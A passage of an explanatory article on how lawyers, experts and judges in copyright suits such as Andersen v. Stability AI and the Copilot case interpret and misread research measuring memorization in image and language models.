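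Even the 0.031% rate doesn't measure how much art the model memorized. DeviantArt, one of the companies that artists are suing over image generators, points out that the 350,000 images were among the most duplicated in the training data. Duplicates are easier to memorize, so the rate for a typical image is probably lower. But the researchers counted two images as a match only if they were nearly identical pixel by pixel, which would miss many copies that a jury might recognize. They were also looking for private images such as people's faces. Carlini thinks a study designed around copyright might have found a much higher rate, but stresses that the team didn't do that experiment.

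#### Similar mistakes on both sides

Stout makes a related mistake with the GPT-2 study. The brief divides the 604 confirmed extractions by the 600,000 samples the researchers generated and gets "about a 0.1% rate". But the researchers checked only 1,800 of those samples. Dividing by 600,000 assumes the other 598,200 contained no memorized text, which turns a lower bound into an estimate. The brief is about privacy, the subject the study was designed for, and isn't a court filing, so people can evidently misread these papers even when no copyright lawsuit is involved.

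Plaintiffs have also overstated what the research shows. Getty Images cited the Stable Diffusion study against Stability AI, although Carlini says the researchers found no copied Getty pictures. The programmers suing over Copilot cited the finding that larger models memorize more as evidence that Copilot was increasingly likely to copy their code. Carlini replies that developers may learn to train smaller models that work equally well, which would reduce memorization.

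Another filing quoted the statement that diffusion models, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, "are explicitly trained to reconstruct the training set". This is true of the training objective, the mathematical function that training optimizes. It doesn't mean that the developer's goal was to reproduce the training images, which Carlini says nobody wants a model to do.

### How the judges read the studies

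Judges have been more careful with these papers than many of the lawyers who cite them. In the Copilot case, Judge Tigar found the study on model size unpersuasive because it didn't focus exclusively on Copilot or its underlying model and didn't involve the plaintiffs' code. He also relied on the paper's statement that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations", as The Decoder's *Court ruling suggests AI systems may be in the clear* reports.

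Carlini agrees with the judge's reading but writes that the team never measured Copilot. The sentence about Copilot presumably summarizes someone else's research. If so, the judge was right that the study couldn't help the programmers, but the study was also weaker evidence for GitHub than the order suggests.

In the artists' case, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), DeviantArt argued that its product could not plausibly reproduce the plaintiffs' art because a study had found only 109 near-copies among 350,000 heavily duplicated images. Judge William Orrick declined to dismiss the claim on that basis, because the artists disputed what the sample size and results implied and the study was only one part of their allegations. The artists also relied on a statement by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could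 "recreate" any of them, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2024).

The artists' theory that the models contain "compressed copies" therefore survived the motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, not whether they are true. The two judges reached different outcomes, but neither used a general study to settle a question about particular works. Judges will find it harder to avoid doing so at a later stage, when they have to decide how much weight to give a study's numbers.

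### What the lawsuits have added

The strongest reason to doubt that lawsuits distort what researchers measure is that verbatim matching began in privacy research, before the lawsuits. Privacy researchers were also early critics of the method. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) warns that checking for verbatim matches should "no longer be deemed sufficient", because a model can change memorized text slightly and still reveal its content.

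If anything, copyright disputes seem to have encouraged researchers to act on that warning. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Lemley, published a search method that counts the slightly altered copies that exact matching misses. Such copies can also infringe copyright. Copyright also gives researchers a reason to measure individual works, because each plaintiff has to prove a claim about a particular book. A privacy researcher might have been satisfied with an average across works.

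Opposing experts can also catch each other's errors. In the book authors' case, the plaintiffs' side had an incentive to report more regurgitation than OpenAI did, but it found a lower rate. That is good evidence that OpenAI's expert didn't get a low rate just by choosing a convenient definition of a match. The comparison can't reveal a problem with the logs themselves, because the two samples overlap and both came from OpenAI.

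This kind of checking works only when both sides of a lawsuit care about the answer. Neither OpenAI nor a newspaper gains much from measuring how often ChatGPT reveals a stranger's address, or whether an AI agent leaks the documents it reads. Litigation is most likely to leave gaps where the person harmed has no copyright to enforce. Regulators, developers or public research funders would have to pay for those measurements.
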